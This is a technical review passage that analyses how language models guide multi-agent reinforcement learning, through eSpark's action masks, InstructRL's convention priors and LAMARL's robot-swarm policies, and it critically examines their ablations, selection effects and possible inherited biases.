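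One entry in the main traffic table also looks like a copying error. The table lists the same delay (958.43 seconds) and standard deviation for MAPPO on the 25-junction grid as on Arterial 4×4. The appendix gives 221.62 seconds for the grid, which is slightly better than IPPO but worse than eSpark's 209.49.

The researchers used one set of training parameters per method in each simulator, without tuning them for individual scenarios. IPPO, like eSpark, ran without an entropy bonus. A better-tuned IPPO might have explored more on its own, so the masks might have improved its results less.

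### Removing GPT-4, and removing retention

The paper includes two reduced versions of eSpark. One keeps retention training but removes GPT-4 and its feedback. Liu and colleagues don't explain how the 16 candidates in this version differ. They are most likely unmasked copies of the previous winner that diverge by chance. The other version keeps GPT-4 but starts every round with untrained networks, and trains them for three times as many steps per round to compensate.

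In the scenarios with 100 products, profit changed as follows relative to IPPO:

| Scenario | Full eSpark | Without retention | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warehouse, normal capacity | +19% | +4% | +9% |
| Chain of two warehouses | +28% | +28% | +9% |
| Chain of three warehouses | +73% | +59% | −26% |
| Half capacity | +34% | +27% | +24% |
| Quarter capacity | +41% | +2% | −31% |
| Average | +39.1% | +24.0% | −2.8% |

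Without GPT-4, eSpark still beat IPPO in three of the five scenarios, and at half capacity it kept more than two thirds of the full gain. GPT-4 made the greatest difference in the other two, the three-warehouse chain and the smallest warehouse. There, the version without it did far worse than IPPO, which brought its average down to −2.8%.

Those two losses are odd, since choosing the best of 16 candidates ten times should not normally produce a worse team than a single training run. Retention may be responsible. If the first round's winner leads because it has found a safe but poor habit, such as hardly ordering anything, every later candidate starts with that habit. A new mask can make the learners abandon the habit by excluding the action, whereas an unmasked copy can abandon it only by chance. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it fits the results at quarter capacity, where GPT-4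 and retention worked much better together than separately.

The benefit of retention is harder to measure. Without retention, the final policy trains for one triple-length round, which is less than a third of the ten rounds of training it gets with retention. Some of the 15-point difference between the averages may therefore reflect longer training.

In traffic, GPT-4 hardly mattered:

| Change relative to IPPO | Delay | Trip time | Waiting time |
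|---|---|---|---|
| Full eSpark | −9.7% | −5.7% | −14.3% |
| Without retention | −9.6% | −4.6% | −11.2% |
| Without GPT-4 | −9.1% | −5.0% | −12.8% |

Averaged over the three measures, the version without GPT-4 improved on IPPO by 9.0%, compared with 9.9% for full eSpark. On Cologne8, it beat full eSpark on all three. Liu and colleagues suggest that masks matter more in stock management than in traffic control because stock management involves more agents and more complex observations and actions. This is plausible, but their experiments changed the task and team size together. For traffic, the evidence suggests that the gain came from repeated training and selection.

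### How much selection can do alone

Selection alone could produce much of eSpark's improvement on the Ingolstadt21 map. IPPO's delay there had a standard deviation of 43.6 seconds. If the results of training runs are normally distributed, the best of 16 runs is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than the mean. Choosing the best of 16 ordinary IPPO runs would then reduce the delay from 343 to about 266 seconds in a single round, without a mask. That reduction is more than three quarters of eSpark's. This estimate is rough because a standard deviation from a few runs is unreliable and eSpark selects by stopped vehicles, not delay.

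IPPO did not get this advantage in the main comparison. It trained for 5.02 million steps in each stock scenario and 2.4 million in each traffic scenario. The paper does not give the length of an eSpark round. If ten rounds took as many steps per candidate as one IPPO run, eSpark's 16 candidates in each round would bring the total to 16 times as many steps, or about 80 million in each stock scenario. If every round were as long as an IPPO run, eSpark would use 160 times as many. The headline gains of 34.4% and 9.9% therefore come from comparing a search over many policies with a method that had no such search.

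Comparing eSpark with the version without GPT-4 comes closest to holding training equal, provided both used the same number of candidates and rounds. In that comparison, GPT-4's masks raised profit by about 42 percentage points in the scenarios with 100 products and improved traffic results by about one point. There is no such comparison for 500 products, where eSpark was supposed to be most useful.

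Even the 42 points may not come entirely from GPT-4's knowledge. Sixteen different masks make the candidates explore differently, which widens the range of candidates to select from. An experiment with random masks, retention and selection would separate the effect of this variety from that of GPT-4's advice. Liu and colleagues did test random masks, but they describe them as an addition to IPPO and mention no selection among candidates.

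### Random masks and hand-written rules

In this test, each agent lost a random 30% of its actions at each decision. The researchers also turned two stock-keeping rules into masks. One allowed only orders between half and twice the size of the (S, s) policy's order, and the other capped orders. As with eSpark, the masks applied only during training.

| Mask | Change in profit, 100 products | Change in profit, 500 products |
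|---|---|---|
| Random | +2.1% | −0.5% |
| Based on the (S, s) policy | −25.9% | +15.5% |
| Upper limit on orders | −23.2% | −32.7% |
| eSpark | +39.1% | +29.7% |

Random masks made little difference on average, but their effects in individual scenarios ranged from a 28% loss to a 23% gain. Since these masks contain no knowledge of stock management, the effects must come from the changed exploration or from chance. eSpark's 7% gains in the small warehouses with 500 products fall within this range and so look uncertain, but its 73% gain in the three-warehouse chain is well outside it.

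The (S, s) rule can work well on its own and still lower profit when used as a mask. In the single warehouse with 100 products and normal capacity, the rule earned 738,000, more than IPPO's 691,000, but IPPO trained under a mask based on the rule earned 394,000. With 500 products, the mask raised profit by about 30% in the normal warehouse and in both chains. Liu and colleagues explain that the mask restricted a team that was already effective with 100 products, but gave useful direction to a team that was struggling with 500. If a language model had written the (S, s) mask, textbooks would have supported its choice, but the mask would still have harmed the smaller teams.

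Upper limits were even less predictable. With 100 products, the hand-written limit raised profit in all three single-warehouse scenarios, including a 29% gain at half capacity, but in the three-warehouse chain it turned the profit into a small loss. GPT-4's published mask includes a similar limit. eSpark can discard such a mask if another candidate earns more, whereas the researchers applied the hand-written limit in every scenario.

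These losses are relevant to inherited bias because the researchers removed the masks before measuring profit. Teams could place any order during the test, yet those trained under the (S, s) mask with 100 products still earned a quarter less than teams trained without a mask. The damage from an unsuitable mask therefore lasted after its removal, but we can't tell from profit alone how much of it came from a learned habit and how much from a lack of practice with the excluded orders.

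In the traffic experiments, the researchers based a mask on the MaxPressure rule, which favours the signal phases with the greatest difference between the number of cars waiting to enter a junction and the number on the roads leading out. The mask kept the four highest-ranked of the eight phases. Delay fell by 0.5% and trip time rose by 1.5%. Random masks produced similarly small changes.

### What the learners did differently

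A chart in the paper shows how often agents chose each order size in the quarter-capacity warehouse with 100 products. IPPO's agents mostly ordered nothing, which avoids overfilling the warehouse but leaves customers unserved. Agents trained under the (S, s) mask often ordered much more than the mean demand and rarely skipped an order. eSpark's agents spread their choices over small orders below the mean demand.

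GPT-4's published mask limits large orders, which also encourages agents to order less at a time. But small, regular orders are a sensible response to a cramped warehouse, so the agents might have learned them from reward alone. Finding an inherited bias would require comparing teams that earn about the same profit but trained under different guides. If one team still ordered less, or served some products worse than others, the guide could be the cause. Liu and colleagues did not make this comparison, and used only one guide, a preview version of GPT-4 from September 2023.

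The experiments also did not test eSpark with deliberately wrong masks. Such a test could make all 16 candidates in the first round ban orders that the team needs, then measure whether GPT-4 recognises the mistake from the reward summary and how many rounds the learners need to recover. The hand-written masks show the damage a fixed mistake can do, but not how well eSpark's feedback would repair it.

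In the paper's impact statement, the researchers promise more robust and reliable AI systems and mention "ensuring they operate within ethical boundaries", but none of their experiments measured ethical behaviour. For example, the average delay could fall while drivers on one side road waited much longer, and the results would not show it. MABIM has a category of tests for robustness, but the researchers concentrated on the tests for large teams, cooperation and competition.

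### Later masks for single learners

Later studies tested some of these missing cases, but with only one learner at a time, so they can't show how a bad mask for one agent affects what its teammates learn.

*CAMEL* includes a test of masks that carry no useful advice. In this method, Google's Gemini 2.0 writes a short program that controls a simulated robot, and the learner may choose only actions within 0.3 of the program's choice. At training step t, out of T steps in total, the limit applies with probability

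εₜ = max(1 − t / (0.2T), 0)

so it always applies at the start, applies half the time after 10% of training, and disappears after 20%. The learner's network also receives the current limits as an input.

The researchers replaced Gemini's program with random guidance and trained the learner with ten random seeds. With the fading limits, the learner's final performance was close to that of ordinary training. When they removed both the fading and the network's information about the limits, the learner failed to learn. The fading schedule probably accounts for much of this difference, although the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

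Gemini's own programs controlled the three robots poorly, scoring between 6% and 13% of what trained experts achieved on a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". Limits based on these programs still helped the ant almost as much as limits based on an expert, and helped the hopper somewhat less. They made little difference to the walker, for which Gemini had not found a workable gait. A weak guide can thus be useful if the learner trains long enough to move beyond its guidance.

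People also helped to choose the guidance in *CAMEL*. Gemini wrote five programs for each robot, and human experts selected one after watching videos of the results. Automatic selection by reward, as in eSpark, could have favoured standing still, because a hopper that stood still scored about 1,000 points, while the selected program, which made the hopper hop forward continuously, scored 408.

A mask can also make actions unlikely instead of ruling them out. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system in which a language model marks the actions that suit the learner's current goal. The learner can still take the other actions with a small probability, so it can discover that the mask was wrong. The strength of the mask changes during training.

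For evidence about different guides, Zhao, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Action Space Compression via LLM-DRL Synergy*, trained agents to book cinema tickets, restaurant tables and taxis in conversation. At every turn, a language model removed replies that did not fit the dialogue, and the learner chose among the rest. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) as the guide, the restaurant task went from 171 possible actions to 86. After 500 rounds of training, the results were:

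| Task | Success without masks | Success with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Cinema tickets | 76.7% | 81.4% |
| Restaurant tables | 58.2% | 79.6% |
| Taxis | 66.8% | 80.7% |

Zhao and colleagues also tried Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, two other language models of similar size, and asked 50 students to test the finished agents. In the cinema task, the students succeeded in 68% of conversations with the Llama-guided agent and 60% with the Gemma-guided one. In the taxi task, the Gemma-guided agent did slightly better. Differences of this size may be due to chance, because the students held 1,026 usable conversations across nine agents and three tasks, an average of 38 for each combination. The agents guided by each of the three models did better than the alternatives without masks, but success rates don't measure whether the agents adopted different habits from different guides.

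A checking program can catch some mistakes before training begins. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks*, had GPT-5 divide a task into steps and write a reward, a mask and logical conditions for each step. A logic solver then searched for cases in which the conditions failed. In a task where an agent must fetch a key, GPT-5 defined one step as complete when a door was open. The solver found that this condition could become false again, because the simulator no longer registered the door as open when the agent stood in the doorway. GPT-5 corrected the condition after receiving the error. This check is more independent than eSpark's, in which GPT-4 reviews its own code. But the solver tests only the conditions for completing each step and for being near the object, not whether the mask excludes a better way of doing the task.

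In this key task, the most complex of the five that Potteiger and colleagues tried, agents with masks succeeded at least 80% of the time on average. Agents without masks, including those with the same rewards, reached at most 70%. In another task, where a robot gripper had to move a block to one of two targets, agents without masks sometimes did better. The researchers attribute this to a bias in the masks that can keep an agent from learning a better solution. They consider the loss minor because the results of the four training runs with and without masks overlap.

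## InstructRL: a language model's suggestions decide which convention a team learns

Unlike eSpark's masks, a prior policy leaves every action available and only pulls the learner towards some of them. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) presents an early version of this idea for teams. Its method, InstructRL, is meant to steer the team towards a convention that a person can follow, not to raise the team's score. A convention, such as driving on the left, is one of several possible ways to coordinate, and it works only if everyone follows it.

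### Many codes with the same score

Hu and Sadigh illustrate the problem with a small game called Say-Select. Alice and Bob have five numbered balls, some worth +1 and the rest −1, and only Alice can see the values. At each step she says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. Any ball he picks up goes back on the table with a value of −1.

A person would expect Bob to pick up ball 3 when Alice says 3, and to stop when she repeats a number. But a code in which 3 means ball 5 and 5 means ball 2 works just as well if both players know it. There are 120 ways to pair five numbers with five balls, and all of them allow a perfect score. The learners therefore earn no extra reward for choosing the code that a human partner would guess.

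The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and the team must play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5. Players have a limited supply of hints, each identifying all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The maximum score is 25, and three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested Hanabi teams trained with a version of IPPO that gave agents a strong incentive to vary their actions. These agents scored 24.5 with their own teammates and 24.4 with agents from other training runs, but only 11.6 with bots trained on human games. Those bots come from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), and the human games follow the H-group conventions, a collection of strategies that players on the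 website hanab.live learn and combine. The agents scored 4.4 with another bot that was programmed to follow the basic H-group conventions.

Agents can also score well without giving hints the same meaning that people do. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), the strongest agents averaged 24.2 points in Hanabi, compared with 18.5 for people. Fukushima and Puphal calculated how often each play should fail if hints meant only what they literally state. When people received a colour hint about one card and then played a different one, their plays failed 61 percentage points less often than predicted. For the agents, the difference was 14 percentage points.

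### From a written instruction to a prior policy

InstructRL starts with an instruction that a person writes once, before training. For Say-Select, Hu and Sadigh wrote "I should select the same number as my partner". A program adds the number that Alice has just said, and GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, scores each of Bob's possible replies. If z(a) is the score of action a, the prior policy is

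p(a) = exp(k z(a)) / Σ exp(k z(a′))

where k is a scale factor and the sum runs over all the actions a′.

The value-based version, InstructQ, builds on Q-learning. A Q-learner estimates Q(τ, a), the discounted reward it can expect after history τ if it takes action a, and normally chooses the action with the highest estimate. InstructQ chooses

a = argmax [ Q(τ, a) + λ log p(a | τ) ]

apart from occasional random actions for exploration. The number λ sets the strength of the pull. The same rule picks the next action a′ when the learner updates its estimate:

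Q(τₜ, aₜ) ← rₜ + γ Q(τₜ₊₁, a′)

The prior affects which action the learner picks but adds nothing to the estimate itself, so Q still measures reward from the game.

The policy-gradient version, InstructPPO, minimises the loss

E Σ [ −log π(aₜ | τₜ) Aₜ + λ KL(π ‖ p) ], with KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / p(a))

The first term makes actions with a positive advantage Aₜ more likely. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the policy moves away from the prior. The paper also writes this as an objective to maximise, but gives the penalty a plus sign there, which must be a slip. LAMARL, a later system for robot teams, applies a similar penalty to continuous actions.

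In Say-Select, Bob learned with InstructQ at λ = 0.25, and Alice used Q-learning without a prior. They learned the intuitive code in all ten training runs. With λ = 0, they found other codes that scored just as well. Early in training, Bob has no evidence for any code, so the prior determines which one he follows, and Alice then does best by naming the ball she wants.

Training on the reward also corrected an error in the language model's suggestions. GPT-J's input included only Alice's latest number, so its suggestions could not show Bob when to quit. When Alice repeated a number, the prior still favoured picking up that ball, but Bob learned to quit. Picking up the ball at that moment loses one point, while quitting loses none. With λ = 0.25, the prior could outweigh this difference only by favouring the ball by more than e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1.

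### Colour hints or rank hints

Experienced Hanabi players often use colour hints to mean "play this card" and rank hints to mean "keep this card". The reverse is equally reasonable. Hu and Sadigh wrote an instruction for the first convention and swapped the words "color" and "rank" to get one for the reverse. For each combination of the partner's last action and a possible response, they asked GPT-3.5 whether to take that response. They scored the response 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. They collected all the answers before training, and the whole project cost about $200 in model fees.

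Hu and Sadigh used ones and zeros partly to keep GPT-3.5's own biases out of the prior. For example, after a hint that the cards in positions A and C were 1s, the model gave "yes" a 4% probability for playing card B and less than 0.01% for playing card E, although the hint had pointed to neither. If they had turned these probabilities directly into a prior, a ratio of 400 to 1 would have given B an advantage of 0.9 points over E at the starting strength of λ = 0.15. With ones and zeros and k = 1, the largest advantage one action can have over another at that strength is 0.15 points. They also halved λ at regular intervals, so this limit was below 0.01 points in the last fifth of InstructQ's training.

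They trained three teams with each method:

| Method | Score with itself | Score with teams from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.96 | 23.77 |
| InstructQ, colour | 23.78 | 23.77 |
| InstructQ, rank | 23.92 | 23.78 |
| PPO | 24.25 | 24.25 |
| InstructPPO, colour | 24.25 | 24.23 |
| InstructPPO, rank | 24.10 | 24.08 |

The guided teams relied mainly on the type of hint in their instruction, while the Q-learning team used both types. Swapping two words in the instruction therefore changed the convention with almost no loss of points, so a fixed bias in GPT-3.5 toward one type of hint can't explain the result.

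The conventions were still partly compatible. An ordinary Q-learning agent scored 21.9 with a colour agent and 21.1 with a rank agent. All the teams started from the same trained policy, which took hints literally and used colour and rank hints equally. That shared start helps explain both this compatibility and why separate runs agreed so well even without a language model.

Mistakes in the prior did little damage. With a shorter instruction, GPT-3.5 answered about 3% of the questions wrongly, and nearly all the errors under the colour version came after rank hints. When agents trained on these answers played with the original agents, they scored only 0.05 or 0.06 points less than the original agents did with each other. The researchers also flipped answers at random and saw no noticeable loss until they had corrupted more than 10–15% of them. Random flips are an easy test, though, because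 they don't all push the team towards the same wrong convention.

### Playing with people

Ten people each played three games in random order: one with the Q-learning agent, one with an InstructQ agent whose instruction they had not seen, and one with the other InstructQ agent after reading its instruction.

| Partner | Average score (± standard error) | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9.8 ± 3.4 | 5 of 10 |
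| InstructQ, instruction hidden | 7.8 ± 3.2 | 6 of 10 |
| InstructQ, instruction shown | 18.7 ± 2.2 | 1 of 10 |

Since a lost game scores zero, the games that people finished must have averaged 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8 points, so knowing the instruction helped mainly by preventing losses. Language guidance did not make the agents easier to play with when people weren't told the instruction. People benefited when the agent followed a rule that could be stated in a sentence or two and someone told them what it was. Hu and Sadigh did not describe the Q-learning agent's habits to anyone, so the study can't separate the value of a simple convention from the value of having any explanation.

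Chirra and colleagues used a much longer description. They gave coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs, the documentation of the basic H-group conventions. The agents wrote Hanabi policies as code, and the researchers then trained neural networks through self-play with an added loss:

L = L_SP − λ E[ log π(a_code | τ) ]

Here L_SP is the ordinary training loss, a_code is the action that the program would choose, and λ is 0.2. The table shows average scores when GPT-6 Astra wrote the program:

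| Policy | With itself | With bots trained on human games | With the H-group bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners without a guide | 24.5 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| The program alone | 21.5 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Learners guided by the program | 24.3 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The guided learners did better than their guide with every partner. They learned the convention from the program and improved on its play through practice. But all these partners were bots that followed or imitated the conventions in the documentation, so the results don't show how well the learners would do with people who play differently.

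### What happens when two conventions pay the same

A general formula shows when a prior decides the outcome. Take a learner that makes a single choice among actions with known values Q(a), and pays a penalty of β times its divergence from the prior p. It maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / p(a))

Setting the derivative for each action to zero, under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives log π(a) = log p(a) + Q(a)/β + a constant. Therefore

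π(a) ∝ p(a) exp(Q(a) / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof. For two actions a and b, the formula gives

π(a) / π(b) = p(a) / p(b) × exp((Q(a) − Q(b)) / β)

If the two actions earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the policy keeps the prior's ratio, so a prior of 0.9 to 0.1 gives a policy of 0.9 to 0.1 for every positive β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training language models. If two answers earn the same reward, weakening the penalty does not raise the probability of the one that was less likely under the starting model relative to the other.

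This is an illustration, and InstructQ's exact rule behaves differently because it always takes the action with the highest total. The table compares how often each rule would choose the disfavoured option, with λ = β and no random exploration:

| Reward of favoured and disfavoured option | β | Soft-prior formula | InstructQ's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any positive value | 10% | 0% |
| 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.1 | 45% | 0% |
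| 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.05 | 86% | 100% |

In the unequal case, both rules begin to favour the better option when β falls below 0.2 / ln 9, or about 0.091.

These numbers are based on fixed rewards, but in a team the value of a convention depends on how many teammates use it. If two learners start from the 0.9 to 0.1 prior and earn nothing when their choices differ, each can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from the favoured convention and only 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1 from the better one. Even at β = 0.05, both choose the favoured convention almost every time. Removing the prior later does not change their choice, because an agent who switches alone earns nothing. Halving λ during training, as Hu and Sadigh did, therefore can't guarantee that a team will abandon a poor convention it has already adopted.

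### Preferences that nobody requested

Someone who wants a partner they can understand can use this effect to choose the convention and lose little or no reward. But the formula works the same way if the preference comes from the language model and nobody has noticed it.

In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024) showed Llama 2 examples of good and bad Say-Select games, asked it for a rule, and used the rule as the instruction in InstructRL's formula. The teams learned the intuitive code without a person asking for it. Even when the researchers corrupted the rules by giving Llama 2 misleading examples, the learners' policies were closer to the intuitive code than those of ordinary Q-learners. Llama 2's own biases, which in this case matched human habits, may have contributed to that result.

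The same researchers also paired InstructRL's listener with a speaker that used a fixed random code. The listener eventually learned the code, but more slowly than an ordinary Q-learner, and a larger λ slowed it further. Reward could correct the prior here because the speaker never adapted to the listener's mistakes. When both partners learn, they may settle on the convention the language model suggests, with no loss of reward to reveal its influence.

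Different guides could also lead teams to incompatible conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal which it is by switching a light on or off. Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 called "on" for dog the natural convention. Two teams that inherited these preferences could each earn the full reward, yet a player from one could fail when paired with a player from the other.

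Testing a guide's first answers might not reveal such a preference. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 language-model agents agree on a letter through repeated pairwise games. Some models showed no significant preference among ten letters in their first choice, yet their groups settled on certain letters more often than others. For InstructRL, a more direct test would be to train several teams without any instruction about hints and see which convention they adopt. Hu and Sadigh's comparison with λ = 0 removed the language model as well as the instruction, so it doesn't show which convention GPT-3.5 would have favoured without an instruction.

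## LAMARL: robot teams trained to stay close to a policy written by a language model

InstructRL's prior ranks a short list of moves in a game, which isn't possible for a robot that can push itself in any direction with any strength. In *LAMARL*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model write a Python function that calculates a suggested force from what a robot observes. The model also wrote the reward, and the robots learned from it, with a penalty for straying from the suggested force.

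The test task was shape assembly, in which thirty simulated robots have to spread out evenly inside a region, such as the letter R, without colliding. Nobody assigns them places. Each robot observes its own position and velocity, the location of a target cell in the region's grid, and any neighbours and unoccupied cells within 0.4 metres. Its action is a force with two components, one along each axis of the floor.

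### From an instruction to two functions

The user supplies a description of the task, a list of guiding questions and some ready-made program functions that the model can call. The model lists the constraints that the robots may need to satisfy and then writes two functions. The policy function adds up one force for each basic constraint, and the sum serves as the prior policy. The reward function returns 1 if a robot meets all the main goals and 0 otherwise. For shape assembly, the model divided the constraints like this:

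| Constraint | Written policy | Written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the target region | Attraction force | Checks it |
| Avoid collisions | Repulsion force | Checks it |
| Move in step with neighbours | Synchronisation force | Leaves it out |
| Explore unoccupied cells | Leaves it out | Checks it |

Finally, the model checks that its policy includes every basic skill and that its reward function covers every main goal. If something is missing, it describes the problem and prompts the user for changes. People can also do the whole review themselves.

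The written policy has no force that leads robots to empty cells, so the learners have to discover from the reward how to fill the shape. The policy does have a synchronisation force, but the reward has no term for synchronisation. If the language model wrote that force badly, the reward would correct it only where it made robots collide, leave the region or miss empty cells.

### How far the penalty pulls a learner

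The robots learn with MADDPG, a method in which an actor network chooses the action and a critic Q scores it. MADDPG normally uses centralised training, but Zhu and colleagues restricted the critic to one robot's observation and action so that the method could handle large teams, which brings it close to independent learning. They also changed what the actor maximises, from Q alone to

Q − α(a − a_prior)²

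Here a is the learner's action, a_prior is the action that the written policy suggests, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

A simple case shows the effect. Suppose that the critic's estimate has its peak at the action a_Q and falls away on both sides as a parabola:

Q(a) = Q_max − c(a − a_Q)²

A large c means that small deviations from a_Q are expensive. Setting the derivative of the actor's objective to zero gives −2c(a − a_Q) − 2α(a − a_prior) = 0, and therefore

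a = (c·a_Q + α·a_prior) / (c + α)

With c = 1 and α = 0.5, the learner's action lies a third of the way from the best action to the prior. If the best force is 0 and the written policy suggests 0.6, the learner settles at 0.2. More training doesn't change this, even if the critic is perfectly accurate. The loss in reward is a modest 0.04, compared with 0.36 for a robot that follows the written policy exactly.

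The pull depends on how much the reward cares about the action:

| c | Distance moved towards the prior, with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0 | 100% |

When all forces bring the same reward, the learner copies the written policy for any positive α. InstructRL chooses between equally good conventions in a similar way, but its prior sets the probability of each separate option.

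Reducing α to zero would remove the pull toward the written policy. But the LAMARL paper describes α only as "the weight" and gives neither a value nor a schedule for reducing it, although it lists many other training settings. If the objective is taken literally, the penalty stays until training ends. It is therefore unclear how much of the written policy remains in the trained robots.

Learners can outperform their guide even under a lasting penalty. *RLingua* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) used a similar penalty to train a single robot arm with controllers that GPT-4 had written. It kept the penalty's weight at 1 and phased out only the steps at which GPT-4's controller acted in the learner's place. In four of five simulated tasks, the learner matched or beat the controller. In the fifth, stacking two cubes, the controller succeeded 44% of the time and the learner almost never did.

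Chen and colleagues' second set of experiments, with 12 other tasks, went better still, but they had first excluded 21 tasks for which they considered GPT-4's controllers unsuitable. For example, GPT-4 could write only paths made of straight segments, and a gripper that opens a door has to move in an arc. The results therefore show that learners can improve on a rough guide, but not whether they can overcome one that makes the same mistake every time.

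### Comparison with other methods

Zhu and colleagues compared LAMARL with three alternatives on all 26 letters. The first, Mean-shift, is a control method that experts designed by hand, and it needs no training. In the second, robots learned from a reward that the researchers wrote. The third, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), derived a reward from 1.5 million examples of Mean-shift's behaviour.

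Coverage is the share of the region's cells within 0.1 metres of a robot. Unevenness measures how much the space nearest to each robot varies across the team, so lower is better.

| Method | Coverage, all letters | Coverage, L | Coverage, T | Unevenness, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMARL | 0.5837 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Mean-shift | 0.5815 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Hand-made reward | 0.5634 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
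| AIRL | 0.5411 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

A coverage of 0.58 is closer to the maximum than it seems, because coverage can't go much above 0.79. The region must have room for a square 0.2 metres wide for every robot, and a robot's disc fills only 79% of that square.

LAMARL did about as well as Mean-shift. Their averages differ by only 0.0022, and the paper doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. LAMARL is more flexible, though, because Mean-shift needs the robots' total area to match the region exactly, which means adjusting a setting for every new shape.

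LAMARL's lead over the hand-made reward is weak evidence about which reward was better, because the learners using the hand-made reward had no prior policy. For the letter R, the paper also reports that the language model's reward without the prior policy gave an unevenness of 0.15, compared with 0.13 for the hand-made reward and 0.12 for LAMARL. This suggests that LAMARL's advantage came from the prior policy, though the result covers only one letter. The comparison also leaves out the prior policy running by itself, so it doesn't show how much the robots learned beyond it.

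Zhu and colleagues then tried all four methods on eight physical robots and judged the formations by eye. LAMARL's robots formed their shapes without colliding, and Mean-shift did well apart from slightly uneven spacing on the letter B. The other two methods had more trouble, especially with R and T.

### What "185.9%" means

With the prior policy, learning was about 1.86 times as fast on average, an improvement of 86%. The paper's abstract reports this as an average improvement in sample efficiency of 185.9%, which most readers would take to mean that learning is nearly three times as fast. The 185.9% is the number of training episodes needed without the prior divided by the number needed with it, averaged over 26 letters. For the letter R, performance levelled off after 1,360 episodes without the prior and after 720 with it, a ratio of 188.9%.

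The ratio measures only when each training curve levels off, not how well the learners perform by then. On R, the learners with the prior also ended with a more even formation. On L and T, learners succeeded only with the prior. Those without it still collided and spread out poorly after 4,000 episodes, 1,000 more than a standard training run.

### How often the model wrote acceptable functions

Zhu and colleagues also tested how reliably o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, writes the two functions. They removed parts of the prompt and counted successes over 200 trials:

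| Prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 68.5% |
| Without the guiding questions | 40% |
| Without the ready-made program functions | 2.5% |
| Without either | 1% |

The researchers counted an attempt as a success if its logic agreed with a reference policy and reward that they already considered correct. A working solution with different logic could therefore fail, and an attempt that repeated a fault in the reference would pass. The test also doesn't measure how well robots would perform after training with the functions.

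Zhu and colleagues describe their method as fully autonomous, but o1-preview almost always failed without program functions that people had supplied. The questions in the prompt also led it towards a particular way of dividing up the task. If the robots inherit a bias from the written policy, it may therefore come partly from the people who prepared the prompt.

*GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a related system from the same laboratory, used language models to write complete programs for ten tasks, including flocking and surrounding a moving target. A program passed if the robots' measured behaviour in simulation met fixed thresholds, and 81% of 1,000 attempts with OpenAI's o1-mini passed. This rate isn't comparable with o1-preview's 68.5%, because the tasks and tests differ.

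GenSwarm also uses a model to review videos of the simulated robots and suggest corrections. In a comparison on six tasks with GPT-4o, the success rate was 74% with this feedback and 71% without it. With 100 attempts per task, such a small difference could easily be due to chance. Ji and colleagues doubt that language models alone can handle more complex tasks and suggest adding multi-agent reinforcement learning, as LAMARL does.

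### Errors that every robot would share

Like eSpark's checking call, LAMARL's review relies on the model's own analysis and runs no trials. It can catch a policy that has no repulsion force if collision avoidance is on the model's list of constraints. But if the model left collision avoidance off the list, the policy and the reward would both omit it and could still pass the review. A repulsion force that is too weak could also pass. The paper doesn't report how many faults the review caught.

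Reading one robot's code is a poor way to predict what thirty robots will do together. Designers can program only individual robots but want a particular behaviour from the group, a difficulty that Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026) call the "micro–macro link problem" in *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*. The paper recommends running the whole group in simulation or with real robots before deployment, and judging the result by a measurement, a human observer or a model that analyses video. LAMARL does run the whole team during training, but the reward used to judge the team comes from the same analysis as the policy, so the reward may share the policy's mistakes.

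When robots share one prior, its errors also don't average out. Suppose each of 30 robots ends up 10 centimetres from its proper place, in its own random direction. The centre of the group then typically moves by about 10/√30, or 1.8 centimetres. If the written policy instead shifts every robot 10 centimetres to the left, the centre moves by 10 centimetres. The distances between the robots stay the same, so a robot can't detect the error from the positions of its neighbours. Some errors appear only in a group. An attraction force that sends a robot through the nearest gap is harmless for one robot but can cause a jam when 30 head for the same gap.

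A reward of 0 or 1 does little to correct such errors while success is rare. A robot that enters the region and avoids collisions, but leaves nearby cells empty, earns 0, the same as a robot that never moves. If nearly every attempt earns 0, the critic's estimate is almost the same for every force. In the formula above, c is then close to zero, so the learner stays close to the written policy. The prior is therefore likely to have the most influence in situations where robots rarely succeed.

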